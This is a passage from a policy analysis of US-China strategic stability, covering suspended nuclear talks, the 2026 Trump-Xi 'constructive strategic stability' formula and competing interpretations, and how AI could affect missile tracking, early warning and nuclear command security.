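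Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, argues that Lin's complaint about the political atmosphere also covered tariffs, technology restrictions and American military activity near China. Kulacki, who works on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, says Chinese experts left an unofficial meeting in Shanghai in early 2024 discouraged. One veteran participant said he had "lost heart". Kulacki thinks it highly likely that the experts' reports to senior officials influenced the suspension. That is possible, but it would be surprising if leaders who had ignored the experts' advice to start official talks then relied on their pessimism.

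A State Department spokesman, Matthew Miller, replied the same day that refusing to discuss arms control because of other disputes "undermines strategic stability", according to VOA's *PRC Suspends Nuclear Arms Talks With the United States*. A day later, a Chinese state newspaper cited analysts who blamed the United States for the suspension and accused it of constantly undermining strategic stability (Global Times' *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024)).

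Each accusation makes sense under its own definition. Under the narrow definition, as Li has argued, two nuclear powers most need to talk when relations are bad. The United States did not trust the Soviet Union either, but it negotiated treaties with Moscow and insisted on verifying them. Under the broad definition, selling weapons to Taiwan damages stability directly, and nuclear talks cannot make up for that. A Chinese official might also worry that continuing the talks as normal would suggest that the sales had no consequences.

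Santoro and Gromoll warned in 2020 that, under the Chinese approach, a crisis over Taiwan could quickly shut down dialogue at every level, just when the two countries needed it most.

But Beijing did not apply the principle to all contacts. In May 2024, when Beijing was already declining another nuclear consultation, Chinese and American officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. The two countries' defense ministers also spoke that month, and nuclear weapons were on the agenda. It is not obvious why these conversations could go ahead if the political atmosphere was too poor for arms control diplomats to meet.

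### What each side wanted

| Request | What the side asking hoped to gain | Why the other side resisted |
|---|---|---|
| **United States:** openness about China's forces and plans | Less miscalculation and worst-case planning | Secrecy helps a smaller force survive an attack |
| **United States:** launch notices, a crisis hotline, steps to avoid clashes in space | Fewer dangerous misunderstandings | China gave no substantive response |
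| **China:** a no-first-use pledge | Protection from nuclear attack and coercion | Nobody could verify it, and American allies would feel less safe |
| **China:** acceptance of mutual vulnerability | A sign that Washington does not seek absolute security | Congress and allies would object |
| **China:** limits on missile defense | Confidence that China could retaliate | The United States wants protection from North Korea |

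The American requests follow from the narrow definition. They would reduce the chance of a mistaken attack or an unnecessary buildup even if the two governments remained hostile. The Chinese requests only partly do. Limits on missile defense would protect China's second-strike capability, which also matters under the narrow definition. The two declarations are mainly about American intentions, so they matter more if political hostility is the main source of danger.

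The sides also disagreed about whether trust or openness should come first. The Chinese said they could reveal more once there was more trust. The Americans said greater openness would create trust, and that secrecy made them suspect China was hiding something important. One Chinese participant compared the American requests to those of a house guest who wants to inspect the bedroom and the closets. In later years, several Chinese participants suggested that China might accept inspections under a specific agreement more readily than a general demand for openness.

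The most persistent argument was over no first use. Santoro and Gromoll call the Chinese reasoning muddled. They argue that if China could rely on an American pledge, it would not need to retaliate, and if it could not, the pledge would be worth little. They suspect that Beijing mainly wanted to weaken American alliances and rule out nuclear use against its conventional forces. But by their own account, the Chinese presumably expected each country to change its forces to match the pledge. Such changes would give the pledge practical effect by making a first strike harder. The two sides never discussed the details.

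Some Chinese participants shared the usual doubts about China's own pledge, and some asked whether it covered Taiwan, since Beijing considers the island part of China. At the Shanghai meeting in 2024, Chinese delegates promised that the pledge would hold even in a war over Taiwan, but they were speaking unofficially.

### A common vocabulary, or a bargaining chip?

Santoro and Gromoll judged the Track 1.5 dialogue a "mixed success". It never led to official talks, but participants came to understand one another much better. Chinese delegates who had once dismissed arms control as Cold War thinking began to ask how verification worked and whether they could observe American and Russian negotiations. At another unofficial meeting in late 2019, some Chinese strategists argued for insulating the nuclear relationship from the wider competition, which is close to the position the State Department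 took in 2024.

There is also good evidence that Beijing used the prospect of talks to seek concessions, or at least to delay limits on its own forces. In 1982 it said it would join nuclear arms control once Washington and Moscow had stopped testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and had halved their arsenals. In 1988 it asked for further "drastic reductions". By 1995 it also wanted both countries to abandon missile defenses and tactical nuclear weapons and join a no-first-use pledge. Later it said only that it would take part when conditions were "ripe". As a weaker nuclear power, China had reason to fear being locked into inferiority, but its changing conditions also meant it never had to negotiate.

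Americans used talks as leverage too. For several years they warned that they might stop supporting the Track 1.5 series unless Beijing agreed to official talks, and then they suspended it. But they wanted another nuclear dialogue, while in 2024 Beijing demanded changes in American policy on Taiwan.

Both readings can be right because they mostly concern different people. Years of discussion changed how Chinese experts talked about nuclear weapons, but the leaders who controlled official talks still made those talks depend on the wider relationship. In December 2024, Zhu wrote that even scholars and retired officials from the two countries still disagreed about the concept of strategic stability, and recommended that unofficial talks settle on a definition before governments began a dialogue. Trump and Xi endorsed the phrase in May 2026 without a definition.

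## The 2026 formula: constructive strategic stability

American officials were already using "strategic stability" to describe relations with China before Trump went to Beijing, and not always in the nuclear sense. On February 25, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that the two countries had reached "a sort of strategic stability". BSS's *Rubio says US, China at 'strategic stability' ahead of Trump trip* (2026) reports that he said both had concluded an all-out trade war would do deep damage. IANS's *Rubio says US-China ties at ‘strategic stability’, flags supply chain risks* adds that Washington remained wary about supply chains, technology and China's growing nuclear stockpile.

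Accounts differ on who came up with the May formula. Wu Xinbo (2026) writes in *Sino-US relations after Xi-Trump summit* that the Americans suggested "strategic stability" while preparing the visit, and the Chinese added "constructive". Wu heads the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai and attended the state banquet for Trump. A research center at Tsinghua University credits Xi with proposing the formula and Trump with endorsing it (CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026)). Both accounts could be true if officials agreed on the words beforehand and Xi then presented them. Only the Chinese government explained what the formula meant.

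### The May texts side by side

The White House published its account on May 17 as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi had briefed reporters two days earlier. Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter that translates Chinese official media, gives his explanation in English in *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*.

| | White House fact sheet | Wang Yi's briefing |
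|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship | "Fairness and reciprocity" | Cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences, expectable peace |
| Most important result | New boards of trade and investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement | The formula itself |
| How long it applies | Not stated | Three years "and beyond" |
| Conditions | None | The three joint communiqués; respect for each side's political system, core interests and right to development |
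| Taiwan | Not mentioned | The most important issue, affecting the whole relationship |

The White House gave the formula one sentence in a fact sheet mostly about trade. "Reciprocity" is also a trade term, meaning that each country opens its market to the other on similar terms. An American who read only the fact sheet could reasonably think the two presidents had agreed to stop fighting over tariffs.

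Wang's explanation covers far more, but it has less to do with nuclear weapons than earlier Chinese definitions did. The definition that Xi and Putin signed in 2016 had a military side, but Wang mentioned none when he defined the new formula. China could fill all its silos with missiles, and the United States could build Golden Dome, without clearly violating any of the formula's four parts.

### What each part would rule out

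Wang said that neither country could cut the other out or prosper without it. Making cooperation the mainstay would therefore rule out decoupling, a deliberate effort to end most trade and investment between the two economies. Whether it would rule out any particular restriction is much less clear, because a government could ban the sale of one product while cooperating on many others.

The call to keep competition within proper limits is more specific. Wang accepted that major powers compete but wanted them to do so fairly, under rules, and without treating one side's gain as the other's loss. A commentary in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, said competition should be like a track meet, not a boxing match, and objected to gaining an advantage by "tying the hands and feet of others". By that standard, the United States could spend as much as it liked on its own AI companies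 but could not stop China from buying advanced chips. Washington could also use this part of the formula against China's industrial subsidies, because Wang asked for fair competition under rules without saying whose rules.

Wang wanted both governments to keep their policies steady and honor their promises, so that differences would stay manageable and relations would not resemble a roller coaster. This would rule out sudden tariff increases like those of spring 2025. It should also stop Beijing from suspending talks on one subject to protest about another, as it did with nuclear arms control in 2024. Keeping promises is also a problem for both sides. By November, China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his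 hand* (2026).

Expectable peace would rule out a war between the United States and China, but it might not rule out a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which Beijing regards as an internal matter. Wang's proposals for avoiding war also mostly require restraint from Washington.

### Taiwan and the "bottom line"

Wang called these proposals the "bottom line". Under them, both countries must abide by the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, in which the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, recognized the government in Beijing, and said it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Both must also respect each other's social systems and development paths, which for Washington would mean not trying to weaken Communist Party rule. They must respect each other's "core interests and major concerns", a category that Beijing can enlarge. The right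 to development gives China another argument against limits on technology.

Most of these conditions concern things that China wants the United States to stop doing, though as written they apply equally to both countries.

Wang said that if the two governments handled Taiwan properly, "the overall relationship will be stable", and that otherwise they could come into conflict. He had the impression that the Americans did not accept Taiwan's moving toward independence. Trump's remarks after the summit gave this some support. He complained that Taiwan had a leader who wanted independence and said, "I'd like to see it stay the way it is".

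Even within this apparent agreement, there is a dispute over what the status quo is and whether it should last. Trump seemed to want nothing to change. Wang says the "real status quo" is that Taiwan and the mainland belong to one China. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan who expected eventual unification, told the Chinese news site Guancha that keeping the peace did not mean preserving the present division.

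Wu Xinbo said China specifically wants the United States to end arms sales to Taiwan and clearly oppose its independence. In November, Trump stopped short of opposing independence, telling Xi that the United States "does not support" it, according to Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

### Chinese scholars on technology and supply chains

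Shen went furthest in widening the meaning of strategic stability. He began with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow distrusted each other but still set up ways to avoid nuclear war. Since then, he argued, new threats to stability between major powers had emerged, including AI, cyberattacks, economic sanctions and "technological blockades". He added that the Soviet–American model did not suit China and the United States, because their arsenals were so unequal and their economies so closely connected. He concluded that the two governments now had to prevent supply chain interruptions and a breakdown in technological cooperation, as well as war.

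On this view, an American or Chinese export control can damage strategic stability even if it has no effect on nuclear weapons. According to the White House fact sheet, China promised to address shortages of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Reuters reported in November that shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. But Shen's examples of conduct that would contradict the formula were all American.

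Shen is not an official, and Wang did not mention supply chains or technology restrictions when he defined the formula. Xi has since come closer to Shen's position. When he met Trump and Putin in November, he said that "decoupling and disruption of industrial and supply chains are not the way to go", according to *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua had already applied the formula to AI in September, when *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026) urged the two countries to combine their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

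Wu Xinbo described Cold War stability as negative because it rested on each side's ability to destroy the other. The new kind, he said, would rely mainly on cooperation and on managing disputes. This describes Beijing's stated aims better than its conduct, since China has been enlarging the nuclear force that makes the older kind of stability possible. Wu expected China's own technical progress, rather than the formula, to end American technology restrictions by making American companies afraid of losing the Chinese market.

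Diao Daming, a professor at Renmin University, presented strategic stability as the alternative to "strategic competition", Washington's term for its China policy since 2017. Diao accepted moderate competition but objected to making competition the starting point of policy. Da Wei and Zhou Wuhua of Tsinghua placed the formula in an era of "dual-core multipolarity", a term that suggests a world of many powers with two at its center. A commentary in China-US Focus made the more modest case that neither country was likely to win the competition outright, and that both wanted to avoid a military confrontation despite their deep distrust.

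Wu said openly that three years of stability would win China "time and space for our development". Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) similarly concluded that Chinese leaders still expect lasting competition and are buying time to prepare for it.

### Washington adds "respect"

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. At the White House he repeated the four parts to Trump and asked that the two countries act on them, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

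The formula also gained the word "respect". In May the White House had based it on "fairness and reciprocity", but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the basis as "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang explained respect as accepting China's political system, core interests and right to development, so the added word could help Beijing argue that Trump had accepted those conditions, even though an American might read it as a courtesy. The White House used the other two words in the title of its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

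China's list of eight understandings includes tariff cuts, drug enforcement, two giant pandas for Atlanta, and a dialogue and incident channel on AI. It does not mention Taiwan, core interests or the communiqués, which suggests that Beijing either did not seek Trump's agreement to its conditions or could not get it. Chinese officials have continued to state those conditions on their own.

Xinhua also reported that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum is the part of the September package closest to what Americans usually mean by strategic stability. It might serve some of the same purpose as the crisis hotline that American diplomats proposed in 2023, although it is unclear from the list whether the memorandum would cover nuclear forces.

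### Shenzhen: an action plan and a declaration with Russia

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to China's account, they agreed to "map out an action plan" for the relationship. The Foreign Ministry gave no details or timetable, and Reuters noted that it also did not mention the trade truce, rare earths or chip controls. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed AI, trade and oil shipments.

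CRI's *Xi Jinping* (2026), a German-language version of China's account, suggests what Beijing might want in the plan. Xi asked that officials keep talking, expand cooperation and reduce existing problems step by step. He also wanted both sides to keep tensions from escalating over differences they could not settle immediately. None of this would commit either government to anything specific.

Two English versions of the Chinese account also describe the formula differently. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the presidents established a "new positioning", while the version on Guangming Online uses "new vision". The Chinese term, *dingwei* (定位), is closer to "positioning", which sounds like a settled description of where the relationship stands. An American official could more easily accept "vision", which sounds like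 a goal, without conceding that the relationship had already changed.

Trump and Xi also met Putin that day, in the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they "committed to maintaining strategic stability and international security". The declaration's four short points cover reforming the United Nations, petroleum supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons, and none of them defines strategic stability. The White House also published the declaration, with the United States first in the title (*U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)).

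The lack of a definition mattered more than usual because Xi and Putin could sign with their broad 2016 definition in mind, and Trump with the much narrower idea that Washington and Moscow had described in 1990.

Under the last point, the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as all five recognized nuclear powers had stated in January 2022. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. This promise is more significant than the statement because China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024.

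The promise does not include limits on weapons, which may be why Beijing could accept it. It also does not specify a date, an agenda or the rank of the officials who would attend. Xi told the other two leaders that they should respect one another's core interests and not challenge one another's "red lines". He did not make this a condition for the nuclear dialogue, at least in Xinhua's account, but China made the same demand when it suspended the earlier talks.

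### How the outside interpretations have held up

Foreign analysts began to disagree about the formula soon after the Beijing summit, and the later meetings provide some evidence about who was right. Liu called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". Trump could advertise deals before the midterm elections, Xi gained time and recognition, and neither had to accept the other's definition. Liu also warned that allies might find the two governments bargaining over Taiwan or technology without them. If this interpretation is right, both presidents should keep using the phrase without defining it and compete much as before, which is roughly what happened in September and November. A detailed action plan published by both governments would be evidence against it, because Washington would have to accept or reject Wang's conditions in writing.

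The German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, saw a Chinese victory. Its commentary, *Beijing Wrote the Script*, explains that the Communist Party governs partly through *tifa*, fixed phrases that officials repeat word for word. A foreign leader who repeats one gives Beijing a record of agreement to use later. The commentary predicts that China will describe American arms sales to Taiwan, or any other step it dislikes, as a breach of the formula.

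The best evidence for this would be a Chinese protest that accused Washington of breaking the formula, followed by retaliation. Beijing had an opportunity to protest at Shenzhen, because new American limits on AI chips took effect on the day of the meeting, but China's account did not mention them. One omission after a friendly summit is weak evidence, though, and Reuters reported that Beijing had vowed to retaliate against such limits. The claim that Beijing wrote the formula is also doubtful if Wu Xinbo is right that the Americans suggested the term "strategic stability". The claim is more convincing if it refers to the explanation of the formula, which was entirely Chinese.

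Christopher Nye of the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington research group, thinks Beijing has downgraded the relationship. Nye's *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference* compares the formula with earlier Chinese labels. The two countries agreed to build a "constructive strategic partnership" in 1997 and settled on a "cooperative partnership" in 2011. In 2013 Xi proposed a "new type of major-country relations", which Washington never endorsed. The 2026 label contains neither "partnership" nor "cooperation". Nye adds that Beijing tends to use "constructive" and "stable" for troubled relationships. Xi applied both words to relations with Japan in October 2025, a week before China and Japan quarreled over Taiwan.

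Xi probably didn't mean to support this comparison, but he did so at the meeting with Putin when he spoke of China's "comprehensive strategic partnership" with Russia and its "relationship of strategic stability" with the United States. But Nye's argument depends heavily on the label. Wang's explanation puts cooperation first, and at the same meeting Xi said that all three countries should be "partners and friends".

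Nye reads the formula as a demand that each country leave the other alone, which would let China blame Washington for any future tariff, export control or arms sale. Chinese complaints about American interference would support this interpretation. His reading of the label would gain support if relations improved and Beijing replaced "stability" with "partnership". But serious joint work on difficult subjects, such as AI accidents or nuclear risks, would suggest that Beijing wanted more than to be left alone.

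Robert Rust, a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is more hopeful. In *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* (2026), he thinks China has changed its position by accepting managed competition. In 2023 Xi had told the American secretary of state that great-power competition did not fit the times. The change may be smaller than Rust suggests, since Diao wrote almost the same thing about "strategic competition" after the Beijing summit. Still, if China now accepts that some competition is normal, the two governments can at least discuss which kinds are harmful.

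Rust also hopes that a steadier relationship will make nuclear talks easier, though he expects China to want American acceptance of mutual vulnerability. The crisis memorandum and the three-way nuclear dialogue are the best signs so far that his hope is justified, but both were still only promises in the latest announcements. They would be much stronger evidence if officials began to meet and kept meeting after the next large arms sale to Taiwan.

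Liu's interpretation fits the record best for now, but it does not rule out the others. Beijing could leave the formula vague while relations are good and enforce its own meaning when they worsen. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that Trump's acceptance of the framework was significant even though the two sides probably interpreted it differently.

Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it partly as a setting for that meeting. The US-China trade truce expires on January 10, and analysts expect the two leaders to extend it in Miami. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that he did not expect much progress beyond "stability and stability".

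## AI that could weaken a nuclear deterrent

Even if Trump and Xi had adopted the narrow, nuclear meaning of strategic stability in 2026, their governments could still have disagreed about AI. The two countries have very different forces, so the same technology does not threaten them equally. An AI system can weaken a deterrent by helping an attacker find missiles and submarines, by misleading the people who must decide whether an attack is under way, or by helping an intruder disable the networks that carry their orders. Any of these could be destabilizing under the American definition.

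### What better tracking would do to the arithmetic

In the earlier example, about 140 of China's 600 warheads survived an American first strike and got past 44 interceptors. If AI helped the United States find more of China's missiles and cut the share of warheads that survived the strike from 25 percent to 5 percent, only about 20 would get through.

An American planner might call this damage limitation. If a war with China had become unavoidable, better tracking would spare the United States about 120 nuclear explosions, so the planner could favor it without wanting to start a war. But it works only if the United States destroys the missiles before China launches them, which requires the same sensors, weapons and plans as a first strike. Chinese planners cannot be sure what an American president intends, and the next president may intend something else, so the safe assumption for them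 is that the United States is preparing to strike first.

The earlier example of a government choosing between striking and waiting gives a rough idea of how a lower survival rate could affect a crisis. If the United States waited and China fired all 600 warheads first, about 590 would arrive. If the United States struck first and 25 percent of China's warheads survived, about 140 would arrive. Striking first would therefore look better to Washington once it put the chance of a Chinese attack above about 24 percent (140 divided by 590). With a survival rate of 5 percent, the threshold would be about 3 percent.

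These figures exaggerate the temptation because they treat every warhead as equally damaging. Twenty warheads could hit the twenty largest American cities, and few presidents would consider that only a thirtieth as bad as being hit by 590. But Chinese leaders would have to rely on an American president seeing it that way for their deterrent to work.

### Finding missiles and submarines

Satellites and drones collect more images than analysts can study, so a mobile launcher may appear in a picture that nobody looks at until the launcher has moved. AI can search the images as they arrive, compare them with radar and radio signals, and learn over months where launchers tend to go.

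Li Xiang, a Chinese contributor to Saalman's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), feared that the United States would use AI in this way to work out how China deploys its mobile missiles, which routes they take and where they would launch. That would remove the "first-strike uncertainty" that Wu argues China has relied on. Li Xiang expected China to respond by keeping its weapons on higher alert, making both sides more inclined to fire first.

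The main evidence in Li Xiang's essay is an experiment that researchers at the University of Missouri published in 2017. They trained a deep learning model, a program that learns patterns from examples, on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites. It found Chinese sites with about 90 percent accuracy in 42 minutes, while a person would have needed nearly 60 hours. It did much worse with camouflaged sites.

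AI has improved so much since 2017 that the speed is no longer remarkable. The choice of target matters more, because an air-defense site usually stays in one place and has a recognizable layout, while a missile truck can drive away or sit in a tunnel where satellites can't photograph it.

AI can help pick out the faint sound of a submarine from the noise of the ocean, and underwater drones can wait in the straits that submarines pass through. Li Xiang noted that the US Navy's research office was already asking in 2018 for studies of how changes in the ocean affect sound, including studies that used AI. But he also thought that a navy that can identify submarines more reliably is less likely to sink one carrying nuclear missiles while hunting for an ordinary one.

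More recent Chinese work makes the same argument in terms familiar to American strategists. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), two Shanghai scholars, divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms race stability, as Schelling's successors do. They argue that AI would simultaneously strengthen American weapons, expose China's missile bases and submarines, and improve American missile defenses. Together, these changes could make a first strike more attractive to Washington. Ding and Jiang also expect China to respond with missiles that are more mobile and better hidden, so American sensors could speed up an arms race even if they never found a launcher.

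Ding and Jiang are less convincing about what the United States can already do. They cite press reports of secret Pentagon projects to predict missile launches, and a 2015 journal article about dropping sensors from stealth drones to map the movements of mobile missiles. These sources are fair evidence that some Americans want to track such missiles, but not that the United States could find nearly all of China's at once.

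American experts tend to classify the same activity differently. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. The Pentagon used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. These priorities may reassure an American reader, but a Chinese reader could point out that the United States would use intelligence analysis to find China's missiles, so the Pentagon is putting its effort into the application that Li Xiang feared most.

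### Why finding them may stay difficult

Some Chinese experts doubt that AI will make much difference, and Alex Richter describes their reasons in a 2025 survey of Chinese writing for the Jamestown Foundation. They argue that drones with conventional explosives cannot easily destroy a reinforced silo and have less range than ballistic missiles. Launchers can hide in mountain caves and other remote places, and no navy could deploy enough underwater drones to search the areas where missile submarines might be. Cai Cuihong, another contributor to the 2019 volume, thought AI could seriously weaken China's mobile missiles, but that it remained extremely difficult to combine many sensors and recognize targets automatically.

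Arithmetic supports the doubters. If an attack destroys 98 percent of the warheads whose location the attacker knows, the attacker must locate about 77 percent of China's warheads to cut the force to a quarter of its size. Cutting it to 5 percent requires locating 97 percent, all at the same moment. The attacker must also keep tracking them, because a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, and a truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour could be 20 kilometers away by then.

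False matches are another problem. If 100 launchers shared the roads with 10,000 other large trucks, a system that recognized 90 percent of the launchers and mistook 1 percent of the other trucks for launchers would pick out 90 launchers and 100 ordinary trucks. The attacker would have 190 targets and would still have missed ten launchers.

China can also make its nuclear forces harder to find. Li Xiang suggested using AI to plan routes that avoid satellites, as well as using camouflage, deception, jamming, quieter submarines and more convincing decoys. Ding and Jiang add that China is developing drones, electronic warfare and lasers that could weaken an opponent's surveillance and command systems.

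Some of these measures are safer than others. Keeping a truck in a tunnel threatens nobody, but blinding an American satellite during a crisis could look like the start of an attack, as American participants in the unofficial nuclear talks warned their Chinese counterparts.

Most of the doubters in Richter's survey were writing in 2020, and their views on what software can recognize are probably out of date. Their points about caves and oceans hold up better, because AI cannot analyze an image or a sound that no sensor has recorded. A survival rate of 5 percent would require much better sensors as well as better analysis, and the rate would probably not stay that low for long once China noticed. But Chinese planners cannot inspect American software, and the United States would keep a successful tracking program secret. They are likely to prepare for such a program well before they know whether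 it works.

### The exposure in reverse

China's sensors are improving too. The United States has no truck-mounted ICBMs, and its 400 loaded silos are at publicly known locations, so AI would add little to a Chinese attack on them. AI would matter mainly for finding the 14 American missile submarines. The Chinese analysts in the Jamestown Foundation survey imagine large numbers of cheap underwater drones that would watch narrow passages and follow any submarine they found.

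The table applies the same fall in the survival rate to both countries. For comparison, it assumes each country faces an opponent with 44 interceptors like the American ones, although China has no such fleet.

| Force under attack | Survival rate | Surviving warheads | Expected arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 600 warheads | 25% | 150 | about 140 |
| China, 600 warheads | 5% | 30 | about 20 |
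| United States, 1,670 deployed warheads | 25% | about 418 | about 407 |
| United States, 1,670 deployed warheads | 5% | about 84 | about 73 |

If each country lost 95 percent of its deployed warheads, the United States would still land more than three times as many as China. China would also find it much harder than the United States would to inflict such a loss. It has about 410 ICBM warheads, too few to aim two at each American silo, and the United States keeps its missiles ready to fire before an attack arrives. For now, Chinese sensors create problems for the American deterrent but do not seriously threaten it.

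This could change if China builds 1,000 warheads or more, because it could then attack American silos and use AI to hunt American submarines. American officials would probably not accept China's assurance that the drones following their submarines were only for limiting damage. They would be in roughly the position China's planners describe today, though with many more warheads to spare.

### AI in warning and command

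A deterrent that can survive an attack still depends on leaders being able to tell what is happening. Early-warning systems produce large amounts of data in a few minutes, and Chinese experts write that it could overwhelm commanders. AI could screen the data, help distinguish a missile from a false signal, and suggest responses. If it worked well, leaders would have more time to think.

China has a particular reason to want this. It is probably adopting the "early warning counterstrike", which requires processing warnings very quickly, according to *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) from CGSR, a research center at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California.

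Early warning also needs to be accurate. One common safeguard is to require two kinds of sensor to agree, such as an infrared satellite that detects the heat of a launch and a radar that follows the missile. China now has both, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that the Chinese military's emphasis on speed, and its attempts to merge data from several sensors, could undermine the safeguard. If one program combines the readings before anyone sees them, a single error in that program could make two sensors appear to agree.

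Chinese writers discuss other ways an AI system could fail. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so engineers have little relevant data for training such a system. An adversary who knew how a system weighed information could feed it misleading signals. Someone could also pass a fake video of a leader ordering an attack to another country's intelligence service.

The United States and China may worry about different errors in warning systems. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and an officer's judgment helped prevent a disaster. Saalman, an American specialist on China's nuclear policy, found that Chinese and Russian experts were also very concerned about failing to notice a real attack in time. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A country that fears losing most of its missiles in a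 surprise attack has reason to choose a more sensitive system, even though it will produce more false alarms.

Horowitz (2026), an American political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that the more confident a nuclear power is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways that speed up escalation. He cautions that it is still early, and that experience may teach people not to trust machines too readily. If he is right, the survival rate of a country's nuclear forces affects how it uses AI in its command systems. American tracking of Chinese missiles could then make the United States less safe by pushing China toward faster and more automated warning.

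A promise to keep a human in charge may not solve this problem. Ding and Jiang note the American policy that a human must approve any use of nuclear weapons, but doubt that the approval would mean much in practice. They mention work at Carnegie Mellon University that cut the time for a military decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They also cite reports that Israeli operators of a targeting system called Lavender treated almost everything it produced as if a human had decided it. An officer with a few minutes to respond to a nuclear warning would have even less chance to question the machine's output.

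However, they overstate how far AI has entered American nuclear command. One of their examples is a modernized system for storing data, which need not involve AI. Another is an AI-controlled fighter jet, which shows that the Air Force is experimenting with autonomy but is weak evidence that AI has a role in nuclear orders. Their better example is a series of exercises in which the Pentagon used AI to combine data and predict the movements of submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads.

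Outsiders cannot settle the question for either country. Mennesson and Harjani (2025) point out in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* that both governments still disclose little about what AI does in their nuclear command systems. Richter adds that China has said little about any specific plans, so its experts' writings are of limited use for predicting what its military will do.

A government could deliberately automate its nuclear forces. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system that Li Xiang describes as designed to launch missiles automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may hope that a frightened leader will back down but cannot expect the same of a machine, so a country with a weak deterrent might be tempted to automate.

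### Cyber operations against nuclear command

An attacker who could cut the link between China's leaders and their missiles would not need to find the missiles. AI makes such an attack more plausible because it can search a large network for weaknesses, exploit them quickly, and rewrite its own code to avoid detection. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology wrote in 2021 that this kind of attack could paralyze a nuclear system so fast that leaders would feel pressure to use their weapons while they still could.

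Uncertainty about who was responsible could make this worse. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Chinese writers also worry that terrorists or a third country could stage an intrusion to set nuclear powers against each other.

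Chinese experts cite as a precedent the George W. Bush and Obama administrations' efforts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear program by cyberattack. Those efforts make their concern about American intentions reasonable, but sabotaging a weapons program is different from cutting off an established nuclear power's leaders from their forces. The Chinese writings in the Jamestown Foundation survey give no example of an AI system cutting off leaders in this way.

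AI can also help defenders find and repair the same weaknesses. Scharre and Depp list cybersecurity among the areas where the Pentagon is still bringing AI into nuclear command. Chinese specialists recommend backup networks and a less predictable design, so that an intruder who disabled one part could not easily guess where the rest was. Li Xiang thought that strategic stability would suffer if only one of the two countries had advanced AI for cyber operations, but that they might deter each other if both had it.

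The comparison with nuclear deterrence is only partly reassuring. A government cannot count the hidden weaknesses in its own networks the way it can count an opponent's silos. It may also be unable to tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack, so even an American operation meant only to learn China's alert level could frighten Chinese commanders.

Experts in both countries take this danger seriously, and they have more in common here than on tracking. Each country depends on a command network that the other might be able to enter, and if a president cannot send an order, having more warheads does not help.

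### A shared rule, and what it leaves out

In its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked major powers to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI and to avoid damaging the global strategic balance. The wording resembles China's older complaint about "absolute security". The ministry also wanted humans to be able to suspend relevant weapon systems at any time. It did not mention nuclear weapons, and its request was broad enough to cover drones, satellites or missile defenses.

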